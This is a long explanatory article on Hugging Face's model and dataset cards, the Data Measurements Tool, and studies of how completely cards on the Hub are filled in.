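# Yacine Jernite on model cards, dataset cards and documentation practice at Hugging Face

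## Jernite's role at Hugging Face and the card templates

Yacine Jernite is Head of Machine Learning and Society at Hugging Face, which runs the largest public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Jernite's team works on the social and regulatory context of machine learning, and much of their own work is about what people who build or share AI systems should document about them, and for whom. According to Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Yacine Jernite*, they did a doctorate at New York University between 2012 and 2018, then two years as a postdoctoral researcher at FAIR, the AI laboratory of what is now Meta. Hugging Face's team page also lists them as co-organiser and data area chair of BigScience, a research workshop on large language models.

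Anyone can upload or download models, datasets and demo applications on Hugging Face's platform, the Hub. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that it had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. The two companies agreed on the $12.93 billion purchase in September 2026, but it still needed clearance from regulators as of 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

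Every model or dataset on the Hub has its own repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. A card is the README file in that folder. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* explains that a dataset card helps users understand what the data contains and how they should use it. According to its *Model Cards*, a model card covers the model's training, intended uses and limitations, including biases. Both can open with metadata, structured fields such as licence and language that software can read and search.

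Model cards and dataset cards grew out of three proposals made in 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, an idea borrowed from the electronics industry, covering its motivation, composition, creation and intended uses. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe language data so that developers can judge how far results might generalise and what biases a system might pick up. Both inspired the model card, according to Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools*. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card as a short document reporting how a trained model performs under various conditions and where its developers intend it to be used.

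### Why a platform should supply the template

Three years later these formats were still not widely used, even for the most popular datasets and models. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei et al., 2021) started from this problem. Angelina McMillan-Major, then at the University of Washington and Hugging Face, is the first of its six authors and Jernite the last. They blamed the low uptake on the effort involved, since good documentation takes time and many researchers lack the resources for it or have never done it before.

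The paper cites a survey of machine-learning projects in India, East and West Africa and the United States that traced later damage to problems with data. Insufficient documentation was a trigger in 20% of the survey's 53 cases, and led teams to lose time on the wrong data or abandon data they could no longer use.

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve research that intervenes directly on human subjects, and researchers have to explain beforehand how they will collect and protect the data. Building a dataset from text that people have already written does not count as a direct intervention, so it does not need this approval, although models trained on the text may well affect the same people. A dataset's creator answers some of a review board's questions when filling in a card, but nobody has to approve the answers.

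As a remedy, McMillan-Major and colleagues proposed that organisations gathering many datasets or models make documentation a required part of contributing. Such an organisation can keep a template, a guide and finished examples in one place. Its staff, who have written many cards, can work with contributors, who know their own data best. The requirement also sets a precedent for later projects.

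The paper tests this idea on two organisations, but only GEM, a benchmark for text-generation systems, imposes the requirement. GEM's curators must document every dataset, and its participants must document every model. At Hugging Face, people who add datasets "are encouraged to fill out as much of the cards as they can". The paper explains that whoever uploads a dataset may not have made it, and so may not know the answers. Hugging Face's documentation is still permissive in 2026, saying only that each dataset "may" have a card. The Hub therefore tests a weaker version of the argument, in which the platform gives contributors a template and encourages them to use it.

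### Who the cards are for

The authors designed the templates using value sensitive design, a method that starts by identifying the people a technology affects and asking what matters to them. They found three groups with a direct stake: the organisation that sets the documentation standard, the dataset and model creators who write the cards, and the downstream users who read them to decide whether a resource suits their purpose.

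The indirect stakeholders are all the other people whom the release of a dataset, or the use of a model trained on it, may affect. The authors gave them high priority in the dataset template because a text dataset holds social information about people who may never have heard of it. An accent or a local phrase, for example, can show where a person grew up and which groups they belong to. Because these readers may not know machine learning jargon, the authors wanted plain presentation and information that is easy to find, which led to several of their later changes.

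### From the first draft to the revised template

The first version had eight sections. Three covered the tasks the dataset supports, the original reason for making it, and its languages. The fourth covered the people involved, including those who produced the language and those who annotated it. The fifth, "Data Characteristics", covered selection and processing. Because users often combine several datasets to train one model, the authors wanted these two sections to reveal differences in subject matter or text formatting that could cause trouble.

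The sixth section gave technical details: the dataset's size, fields, sample entries, suggested metrics and split between training and test data. The seventh covered known limitations under two headings, one for social bias and the other for flaws such as surface correlations, which are patterns that let a model score well without doing its intended task. The authors reasoned that deploying a model that relies on such patterns could do as much harm as deploying a biased one. The last section covered licensing.

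They tried this version on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They drafted a card for SNLI and sent it to the Hugging Face team and the dataset's curators for comment.

The resulting template has five main sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information. The biggest change was to merge the sections on people and data characteristics into a single account of how the dataset was made. That account opens with the curation rationale, which explains why the dataset was built this way, because readers need it to understand every later choice. "Dataset creators" became "dataset curators" to distinguish the people who select and arrange the data from the people whose words it contains.

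The authors also added a section on personal and sensitive information to help protect the privacy of people in the data and help users comply with existing regulations. They expanded the limitations section into one on considerations for use, with a prompt about the dataset's possible positive and negative social impact. This prompt is harder to answer than the first draft's because curators have to consider what people will build with the dataset, which they don't need to do to list its flaws.

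### The guide, the placeholders and the living document

Headings alone would have left inexperienced writers stuck, so the authors also wrote a guide to what each section should contain. They meant the card to help people whose dataset has no accompanying paper, who can use it as a first piece of documentation and later as a checklist for writing a paper. They also meant it for people who have already published, since the card has no page limit and more people can read it.

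The card also differs from a paper in that McMillan-Major and colleagues meant people to keep updating it. They hosted the cards on GitHub, a site for storing and jointly editing code, where any member of the community could propose an addition or correction. They thought this mattered most for the section on using the data, since people discover new problems as they put a dataset to new uses.

The template's sections came filled with the words "More Information Needed". The placeholder marks each gap for readers and for anyone who could fill it, which suits a platform where the uploader may not be the curator. But nothing stops uploaders from leaving it in place, and later studies of the Hub have counted how often they do.

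The authors also saw that if cards across the library had the same fields filled in, Hugging Face could use them together to find which tasks and languages had few datasets and work on the gaps.

### The ELI5 card as an example

The paper prints a finished card for ELI5, a dataset Jernite helped to create while at FAIR. The name is short for "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset as the first large-scale one for long-form question answering, in which a system has to write a detailed answer of several sentences. The 2019 abstract describes about 270,000 threads from that one forum, while the card also covers two more forums, on science and history.

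The description and the section on structure give an engineer enough information to plan an experiment. The description covers what the dataset can be used for and how well models were doing at the time. The best result listed is a ROUGE-L score of 0.149, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much a model's answer overlaps with a reference answer. According to the section on structure, each entry holds a question and its answers, ranked by readers' votes. The section also gives the number of training examples from each forum (272,634, 131,778 and 98,525) and describes how the curators kept duplicate questions from appearing in both training and test data.

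The account of how the dataset was created is more useful to someone deciding whether to use it. The curators took posts from August 2012 to August 2019 from the Pushshift archive, keeping questions that scored at least 2 and had at least one answer that did too. The writers were Reddit users, and the card has no further demographic information about them. According to the card, the curators removed the speakers' IDs "but did not otherwise anonymize the data", and some posts concern public figures or people who had appeared in the news.

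The card's section on considerations for use warns that parts of Reddit have serious problems with sexism and harassment, and that a model might learn these biases. It cites some mitigating evidence, such as a 2015 finding of very low toxicity in the science forum, but says that nobody has yet analysed well enough whether the forums' rules reduce toxicity. It says a Western slant is likely, which matters most for history, and tells users not to treat the answers as ground truth. It also says that the licence depends on the legal status of the Pushshift data, "which is unclear".

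After Reddit changed the terms of access to its API, which software uses to fetch posts, Jernite co-authored *Add warning about unavailability of source data*, an edit that put a red notice at the top of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5*. Above that notice, a later edit added a banner that called the dataset defunct and no longer accessible. The version of the card on Hugging Face in September 2025 still named Jernite as the point of contact.

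Further down, the ELI5 card was out of date. It still described a coherent answer to a complex question as "beyond the ability of even the larger existing models", a sentence from 2021 that chatbots have long since made false. In August 2026 Hugging Face's documentation still recommended the card to newcomers as a way to learn the conventions. The card is a good example of what to write but a poorer example of upkeep, although few datasets are as well placed to be maintained, since this one has a curator on Hugging Face's staff.

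### The version for GEM

None of the datasets in GEM had a card when the benchmark's organisers began. They adapted the Hugging Face template, tried it on two datasets, CommonGen and ASSET, and revised it after feedback. Most of the changes follow from the nature of text generation. The input and output may both be natural language, from different sources, and each needs documenting. The organisers covered this in the guide instead of adding new sections. They did add a field for the communicative goal, because how a text should be judged depends on what it is meant to achieve. For ASSET, a set of simplified English sentences, the goal is to make the originals easier for non-native speakers.

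Other additions are specific to the benchmark and cover why the dataset is part of GEM, what the organisers changed in it, and where to start reading about the task. There is also a question about underserved communities. In a language with few resources, a dataset may record only a handful of speakers, such as the students in one experiment, and a model trained on it may still be taken for a general model of the language. Speakers from a small community are also easier to identify. The answer on ASSET's card is one sentence, stating that English is a language with many resources. That is enough for English, but it also shows that a writer can complete a field with very little text.

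The paper includes a model card for GEM but not for Hugging Face. The GEM card has sections on social impact, reproducibility and evaluation. The authors thought people would be overwhelmed if asked to foresee every effect of a model, so the card's writer instead picks one design choice, thinks of one way it could harm users or others, and proposes a way to measure that harm. The guide's example is a summarisation system trained on English Wikipedia, which has known gender biases, with tests for whether those biases appear in the summaries.

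### Three risks

McMillan-Major and colleagues named three risks in requiring documentation. Cards may go out of date, leading people to make harmful decisions based on wrong information. A standard may burden inexperienced or poorly funded researchers who already struggle to publish. And some authors may use a card to justify work that does known harm, describing the harm without addressing it.

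The living document is a direct answer to outdated cards, though the ELI5 card shows its limits. The format let Jernite and others post the most important fact about the dataset at the top of the page, but it did nothing to ensure that anyone reread the rest.

The template, the guide and the chance for others to fill in gaps all reduce the burden on researchers but do not remove it, and the Hub excludes nobody for an incomplete card. That leniency has a drawback, because the paper's main argument relies on organisations making documentation a condition of taking part. A stricter platform should have more complete cards but may shut out more people. The authors did not claim to have settled this, and their closing statement on social impact lists the higher barrier to entry as a remaining risk.

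Nothing in the dataset template addresses the third risk. The ELI5 card lists incomplete anonymisation and an unclear licence but offers no remedy for either. GEM's model card comes closest, since proposing a measurement is at least a first step towards finding out how bad a problem is, but the writer does not have to carry it out. The paper acknowledges this limit in general terms, stating that documentation helps people communicate their decisions and "is not a direct solution to the harms caused by ML systems".

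### The model card guidebook and writing tool

In 2022 Hugging Face did similar work for models, on a much larger Hub. Its *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) presented an updated template, an annotated version that explains how to fill it in, a writing tool, a user study and a review of other documentation methods. The 2021 paper had reported nearly 10,000 models in the company's main library, and the guidebook reported 101,041 on the Hub. Mitchell was also first author of the original model card proposal. Jernite did not co-write the guidebook.

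The team based the template partly on existing model cards. It found that most downloads went to the top 200 models, looked at which sections recurred in the cards of popular language models, and grouped those sections under common headings, using the card for BigScience's BLOOM model as a guide. Developers will recognise a template made this way, but the method would be a poor way to find topics they tend to avoid. For those, the team had the academic proposals it also reviewed. The team then wrote cards for several dozen models and used the Hub's discussion and editing features to gather feedback and check the information.

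The writing tool addresses the obstacle that the 2021 paper had identified, the effort of writing. It lets people produce a card without programming and helps teams divide the sections among themselves, which is useful because in most organisations the person who knows the training data is probably not the one who knows the legal position. Ezi Ozoani made the first live version on 3 October 2022, according to the change history of Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool* (2022).

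The guidebook's larger aim was to make the model card a "boundary object", a single document that developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and people affected by a model can all use. The guidebook acknowledges that this is difficult, and its user study supports this. Respondents saw several formats, including an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani and a semi-interactive one by Ozoani. According to Hugging Face's summary of the study, most people found Rajani's card overwhelming, and several felt the same about Ozoani's, though less strongly. Several suggested keeping a basic card for everyone and adding the interactive version for more advanced readers.

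## The Data Measurements Tool

In November 2021, a year before that user study, Hugging Face released the Data Measurements Tool, an open-source library and interactive web page that compute statistics about the text in a dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing the Data Measurements Tool* (2021), a written card is a necessary first step, but people also have to measure and explore a dataset to get a good sense of what it holds. Most people agreed that many disciplines should have a say in how developers build datasets, but analysing the raw data took complex coding skills, which kept out many people from those disciplines. The web page let them look at the data without writing code.

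Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, started the project. Hugging Face's *data-measurements-tool* (2021) records that Jernite made the first commit to the code repository on 20 July 2021. Later commits in Hugging Face's *Commit History* show Jernite fixing the interface and the handling of stored results, alongside Margaret Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni and Ezi Ozoani.

### From missing values to clusters of text

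The page began with a description of the dataset from the Hub and a count of missing values, so users could check that they had the data they expected. It then showed the vocabulary size and the frequency of each word. The tool counted function words such as "the" and "of" as well as nouns and verbs.

For labeled datasets, the tool showed how many examples had each label. This matters because a model can do well on lopsided data without learning much. If 90% of a set of film reviews are positive, a model that always answers "positive" is right 90% of the time. The tool also gave the mean, median and range of text lengths, which help spot outliers, and listed duplicate texts with how many times each appeared.

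The next check used Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency in ordinary language is roughly proportional to 1/r^α, where r is the word's rank by frequency and α is near 1. If α is exactly 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, and the tenth a tenth as often. The tool found the α that best fitted the dataset and the lowest rank from which the fit held.

Hugging Face offered rules of thumb for reading the result but warned against relying on them too heavily. An α above 2, or a minimum rank above 10, suggests that the text is unlike natural language, perhaps because it contains HTML code from web pages. The launch post also suggested that people who enjoy optimisation could try to bring α as close to 1 as possible while building a dataset. Checking the fit is a sensible way to find debris, but a good fit is weak evidence of a good dataset, since fluent abuse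 can also follow Zipf's law.

The tool grouped similar texts into a tree of clusters to show what they were about. It used a separate language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that software could calculate how similar two texts were. Users could see the five most representative examples at any point in the tree, or type in a sentence to find the clusters closest to it. This let people with no programming experience get an idea of what hundreds of thousands of sentences were about.

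### Word associations

The last measurement was the one most directly concerned with social bias. Normalized pointwise mutual information, or nPMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

nPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / (−ln p(x, y))

Here p(x) is the share of sentences that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score approaches −1 for words that almost never appear together, is 0 for words that appear together as often as they would by chance, and reaches 1 for words that only appear together.

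In an invented dataset of 10,000 sentences, "nurse" occurs in 100, "woman" in 200, and both in 20. By chance, the two words would be expected to occur together in 2 sentences, so they do so ten times as often as expected. The nPMI is ln(10) divided by −ln(0.002), where 0.002 is the share of sentences containing both words. That is 2.30 / 6.21, or about 0.37. "Man" occurs in 400 sentences, 4 of them with "nurse". That is the number expected by chance, so the nPMI is 0.

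The tool subtracted one score from the other to get what it called a bias score, here a gap of 0.37 towards "woman". The gap shows that this text links nurses with women more than with men, even after allowing for "man" being the more common word. It doesn't show who the nurses are, because "the woman thanked the nurse" counts as much as "the woman is a nurse". It also doesn't show whether the text exaggerates the share of women in nursing. Finding out whether a model trained on the text is biased requires testing the model, because bias also depends on the rest of the training data and on how developers train and adjust the model.

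Hugging Face's (2021) code for this measurement also departs from the formula above. It counts sentences that contain both words, but it calculates a word's overall probability as its share of all the words in the dataset, which is much smaller than its share of sentences. It also divides by a different normalising term. As a result, two unrelated words can score well above zero. If every sentence in the invented dataset had 20 different words, the code would give about 0.41 for "woman" and 0.20 for "man". The order is the same, but a user who took zero to mean "no association" would misread the second score.

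A comparison of two identity terms also omits any word that occurs with only one of them, according to the script Hugging Face supplied for running the measurement. If "nurse" and "man" had never appeared in the same sentence, the comparison would have omitted "nurse", even though the text would have been more one-sided. Users looking for stereotypes could therefore miss some of the most extreme cases.

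### The first version and the promised extensions

The launch version covered a few popular English datasets, including SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and C4, a large collection of web text. For nPMI, users had to choose from a fixed list of terms for gender and sexual orientation, with none for race, religion or disability. The team had picked the terms because they came up often in the datasets it was working with.

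Hugging Face promised to extend the tool in the "coming weeks and months". It would cover more languages and datasets, accept users' own datasets, support building a dataset step by step, and let users enter their own words for the nPMI comparison.

A card that Jernite wrote for Hugging Face's *Data Measurements Tools* lists ten English-language datasets with measurements computed in advance, including film reviews, Amazon reviews and two collections of hate speech. The card contains little more than a title and the ten names, and Jernite labelled the edit "minimal_card". The instructions in Hugging Face's *Data Measurements Tool* also explain how to measure a chosen dataset from the Hub, which widened the choice a great deal, but only for people comfortable with a command line.

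The team also added code for perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text and can expose garbled sentences. There is no sign of a version for other languages. When Ozoani used the web page on a new dataset in 2023, the nPMI comparison still offered only gender and sexual orientation terms, and users could not enter their own words.

### *Measuring Data*

A year after the launch, members of the team argued in *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) that measuring a dataset should be a recognised task in machine learning, with a shared vocabulary. Jernite is one of the paper's ten authors. Researchers had already proposed many suitable statistics, but under names such as "quality criteria", "intrinsic metrics" and "characteristic metrics", and often without connecting their work to each other's. The paper collects these proposals and contains no experiments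 of its own.

"Measuring Data" defines a data measurement as something that quantifies a property of the data, comes from the data's own composition, and consists of units or derives from them. In text, a unit can be a character, a word or a sentence. The paper sorts measurements into five categories: distance, density, diversity, tendency and association. The Zipf check is a measure of tendency, because it summarises a whole distribution, and nPMI is a measure of association. Duplicate counts fall outside the five categories, and the paper notes that counting and removing duplicates was not yet normal practice, despite evidence that duplicates harm language models.

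Some developers had come to regard their datasets as too large to document. No one can read hundreds of millions of web pages and describe them on a card, but software can compute many of these statistics quickly, even while the data is still being collected. A developer who sees average sentence length change from one batch to the next can decide whether to keep using that source. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest applying the same measurements to a model's output, to look for patterns the model has learned.

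They acknowledge that many measurements depend on a second model, so the result describes the dataset as seen through that model and carries the model's biases. This dependence, which affects the tool's clusters, is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a measurement come from the data's own composition. Such results are directly comparable between datasets only if everyone uses the same model. Even the Zipf check needs care, because natural languages follow Zipf's law to varying degrees and with different exponents.

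Mitchell and colleagues also warn that numbers look more objective than they are. People decide what to measure, and a figure without context can lend "an undeserved veneer of objectivity" to a partial evaluation. They want anyone who reports a measurement to define it and state its assumptions, for instance in a datasheet or data statement. They also accept that numbers alone can't tell readers everything they need to know, such as the circumstances in which people annotated the data, so on this view measurements belong on the card next to the written account.

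### The copy for IDEFICS

Hugging Face put that into practice with OBELICS, a dataset of web documents with text and images that it used to train IDEFICS, a model that works with both. The company's *IDEFICS_Data_Measurement_Tool* (2023) was a separate copy of the tool for this data, and Ozoani made every change to it on 22 August 2023. According to Hugging Face, the code prepared six sets of results: general statistics, labels, text lengths, duplicates, nPMI and the Zipf fit.

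Ezi Ozoani then wrote up the nPMI results for the OBELICS card in *Updating to include DMT evals on dataset*. "Government", "jobs" and "escort" were more strongly associated with "she" and "her", and Ozoani classed "escort" among the more harmful associations. "Colour" was more strongly associated with "him" and "his". The dataset's creators could hardly have known these associations from memory. They appear in the section on considerations for use, which covers bias in the card template.

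The evidence behind them is thin, however. Ozoani measured about 50,000 of 141 million documents, and the passage omits how the sample was chosen. It also gives no scores, so readers cannot tell a slight lean from a strong one. The tool measured only text, although *Measuring Data* had warned that text and images together can produce harms that neither shows alone.

Ozoani's passage referred readers to the live copy of the tool for more detail. Hugging Face's *IDEFICS_Data_Measurement_Tool* shows that the page had a runtime error by July 2024 and still had one in September 2025. The written summary remained on the card, but readers could no longer open the charts it referred to.

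### Upkeep, and the statistics the Hub offers now

The original tool lasted a little longer. The page for Hugging Face's *data-measurements-tool* (2023) was running in June 2024, but by November it displayed a build error, meaning the Hub could not assemble the program from its files. The error was still there in October 2025. In April 2026 the project's GitHub page still carried a "Doing Construction" label and listed no released version.

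Mitchell made the last three changes in the Hugging Face log, all to the list of software the tool needs to run. Their messages do not explain why the page failed. Mitchell's message for one change in an earlier round of repairs was "Plz work." Much of the upkeep went into these software requirements, which are mentioned in the titles of 22 of the 50 most recent changes.

Hugging Face also rewrote one part of the tool, nPMI, as a module for Evaluate, a programming library. People have to write code to use the module. Hugging Face credits the module's method to a 2021 paper by Osman Aka, Mitchell and others. *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub*, a 2022 paper by Von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, presents the library as a way to support best practice in measuring both models and data.

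Visitors to a dataset's page now get something simpler. As of August 2026, Hugging Face's *Data Studio* displays the data as a table, with a small graph above the columns showing how balanced the labels are, how long the texts are and what share of the values is missing. Visitors can filter the rows and search for a word. Hugging Face's *Explore statistics over split data* gives such figures for CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. Its training data has 8,551 sentences, 6,023 of them acceptable and 2,528 not, with a median length of 37 characters.

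These statistics appear automatically for datasets in a supported format, so they are available for far more datasets on the Hub than the ten the tool covered. They include only the simplest of the original measurements. As of March 2025, Hugging Face's published list of the statistics did not include vocabulary size, duplicate count, Zipf fit, clusters or word associations. Visitors can compute some of these in their browser with SQL, a database query language, but this requires the technical skill that the 2021 tool was meant to make unnecessary.

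For datasets above 5 GB, the Hub computes the statistics only on the first 5 GB, which Hugging Face considers "a large enough sample to represent the full dataset accurately". That is reasonable if the rows are in random order, but if a dataset is sorted by date or source, the first 5 GB could differ a good deal from the rest. For OBELICS, which is 377 GB, the first 5 GB is a little over 1% of the data.

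## What cards on the Hub contain and omit

The Hub can compute a dataset's statistics automatically, but a person has to write the card. In *Studying AI Act Mentions* (November 2026), Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold counted the public repositories created on the Hub up to 2 September. They found a README in 66.4% of about 3.03 million models and in 71.1% of about 1.03 million datasets. Their dataset total is roughly twice the figure Jensen Huang gave, and they do not explain the difference.

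They checked only whether the file existed, and warn that it may have no meaningful content. So a README containing only the untouched template, with "More Information Needed" under every heading, counts the same as the ELI5 card.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets that were on the Hub in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a README, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text. By 2026, the share of datasets with a file rose to 71.1%, while the number of datasets grew more than fortyfold. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did not count how many files were empty, so the share with a written card could still be well below 71.1%.

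Model cards also seem to have become more common. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reported documentation for 39.62% of models and 28.48% of datasets. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues, including Nazneen Rajani and Ezi Ozoani, analysed 32,111 model cards. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, Liang's team found that fewer than half of models had a card and that people rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact.

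### How often cards mention the AI Act

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected the cards to see how developers were responding to the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. They chose a cut-off date one month after the European Commission gained the power to fine those providers, to give developers time to react.

They searched cards, discussion threads and commit messages (the notes people attach to changes) for the law's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA". Two of them labelled every match separately and agreed on 96% of the labels. Most of the false matches came from "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language. After removing false matches and non-English text, they were left with 1,394 cards out of about 4.2 million (0.033%), along with 41 discussions and 132 commits.

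About four in five of these cards included a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a single sentence or paragraph. Some owners asserted that their model complied, and others said compliance was up to users. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues concluded that the statements were more about who is responsible than about how anyone complies, which leaves outsiders little to check. In nine cards, the owners argued that the law did not apply. One reasoned that a model trained with fewer than 10²³ computing operations fell below the Act's threshold for general-purpose models, but that threshold comes from non-binding guidance, not the Act's own definition.

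Outsiders could, in principle, use the discussion threads to challenge a repository's owner. Of the 41 threads, 15 alleged a violation, but one user opened ten of those. Commenters reported that user as a spammer in three threads, and repository owners hid two. Four of the other five were about licensing and copyright.

The low number of mentions is weak evidence that developers are breaking the law. A developer can publish the required information without naming the Act, and many models on the Hub, such as small classifiers, are not general-purpose models. The count also excludes gated repositories, which users can open only after accepting the owner's terms. But it suggests that few developers use their cards to explain how they comply.

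### Missing sources, licences and warnings

Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, examined the cards of 11,682 ungated datasets with at least 500 downloads each. Only 3.47% of the cards (about 400) described their source data and 6.81% (about 800) had a section on bias and limitations, according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' summary of the results. The 2021 template has a place for both subjects. Kapitsaki also found that some of the datasets had fields for personal or other sensitive information.

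Tracing a dataset to its origin requires several pieces of information together. In *The Operationalization Gap*, Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026) checked 29,000 dataset descriptions on the Hub and on Zenodo, a repository for research data. They looked for someone accountable for the dataset, a statement of where the data came from, and something a reader could use to trace it. Some descriptions included some of these, but descriptions with all three were extremely rare.

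The metadata has large gaps too. Of the 554,300 datasets covered in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 10.2% had a language listed and 12.9% had a task. Storage size, which uploaders don't have to enter, could be estimated for 91%. With so few languages listed, the search for neglected languages that McMillan-Major and colleagues had in mind would mostly show which uploaders fill in the field.

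Most models and datasets on the Hub declare no machine-readable licence. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, studied 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets, when the Hub had about a quarter as many models as in 2026. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report that 37.8% of those models and 27.6% of those datasets declared a machine-readable licence.

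Even a declared licence can be incomplete. Permissive licences such as MIT let people reuse a work with few conditions, often only passing on the attribution or licence information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 462 items with permissive labels from some of the most followed organisations on the Hub. Only seven came with both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 items or Hugging Face's own four had both.

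Model cards tend to be strongest on technical detail. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 of them and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, although Hugging Face's 2022 template was meant to supply common headings.

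### Why the percentages differ so much

About 60% of the model cards that Mamirov and colleagues studied mention bias, but only 6.81% of the dataset cards in Kapitsaki's study have a section on it. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues studied 500 sentiment-analysis models, which judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, and found no information about bias, risks or limitations on 96% of the models' cards.

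These figures measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues counted a topic as present even if the card gave it only a vague sentence, while Kapitsaki's figure is for cards with a section on it. Kadasi and colleagues had four people compare each card with 39 items in Hugging Face's template, and used the majority judgement. Mamirov and colleagues' 100 cards also span many types and sizes of model, whereas Kadasi and colleagues' sample covers models for a single task, many of them small.

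Completeness figures also depend on which cards a study leaves out. Yang and colleagues reported that all five of the template's main sections were filled in on 86% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets and 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. Both figures exclude datasets with an empty card or none at all. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite them as the shares of datasets that have documentation, but every card counted had some text, and most of those for datasets with no downloads were incomplete.

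Studies from different dates are hard to compare because the Hub grew so quickly. A lower percentage in a later study could come from new uploaders who write less, even if the older cards had improved.

### Popular models and datasets

One could argue that most of these gaps do little harm, because few people use the repositories concerned. In Yang and colleagues' data, 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads, and the 30.9% of datasets with a written card accounted for 95%. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that scored model cards from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most downloaded models did better than the bottom 1,000. Kadasi and colleagues found that models with fuller cards tended to have more downloads (a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match).

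Someone who downloads a popular dataset will probably find a card with text on it, which makes the counts of missing cards less worrying, but even these cards can have gaps in content. On the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, the description took up 36.2% of the text and the structure of the data 33.6%. The section on considerations for use took up only 2.1%, so a card can have all five sections and still contain very little about what could go wrong.

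Kadasi and colleagues' figures allow a similar test for models. Their 500 models were the most downloaded of 1,207, but the top 100 had over 99.99% of the downloads, so people barely used the other 400. Only about 20 of the 500 cards had anything on bias, risks or limitations. Even if all 20 belonged to the top 100, about 80 of the models that people used had no such information. The few models with the most downloads could still be among the 20.

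Downloads are also an imperfect guide to who is affected. Sivizaca Conde and colleagues found that datasets on the Hub linked to model training disclosed more about their origins than other datasets, though complete information was still uncommon. Completeness was more closely associated with the attention a dataset received on the platform than with its use in training models. A dataset with few visitors can end up in a widely used model, and the people who encounter its flaws may never see its card.

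### Why people leave gaps

Spaces, the Hub's demo applications, need a card with configuration settings to run, so 99.5% of them have one, compared with 66.4% of models. But the Hub requires only the settings, so the rule gives Space owners no reason to write about limitations.

Writing an optional card competes with other work. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software. Among the publishers who answered the question, 64% said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully. The technical complexity of capturing all the details was an obstacle for 38%, and the lack of a clear standard was one for 28%. Only 22% of publishers reported complete documentation for more than four-fifths of their models. About 7% of the publishers invited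 took part, and those who care about documentation were probably more likely to reply, so documentation may be less complete overall than the survey found.

Other uploaders lack the information they would need to complete a card. The 2021 authors foresaw this problem for datasets. It now applies to models as well, because many developers adapt someone else's model and cannot describe training data that its first developer never disclosed. In the survey, 40% of publishers and 45% of users said that undocumented base models made it hard to trace a model's origins.

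For *Navigating Uncertainties* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the United States and the EU about how they decide what to document. The interviews help explain why cards have more technical detail than warnings. They cannot explain why some people write nothing, because all 17 developers had written documentation for generative AI models on open platforms.

Several developers reported what was easy to measure. One had tested a model for gender, race and age bias with an established benchmark, which was simple to run and let readers compare models. The same developer left out hallucinations (false statements by a model) because companies rarely used benchmarks for them. Another said they would evaluate "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". This developer considered bias and toxicity too hard to document because they vary between cultures,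 although researchers have developed ways to measure both.

Some developers had the information but had reasons to withhold it. One said some of their training data was copyrighted and distributing it could cause legal trouble. According to Tang and colleagues, developers in this position might give the size of a dataset but hold back details that could reveal a violation. Another worried that releasing a dataset would help competitors. A third asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Only 13% of the publishers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey said competitive concerns often or always held them back, so these concerns may be less common than lack of time. People may also be less willing to admit to them.

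It was also unclear who was responsible for reporting bias. One developer saw no need to report bias when the training dataset was public, and supposed that others might be evaluating it. Another developer's organisation had an ethics team that tested the model and helped write the section on bias and limitations. Tang and colleagues found that developers with this kind of support had the most detailed risk sections.

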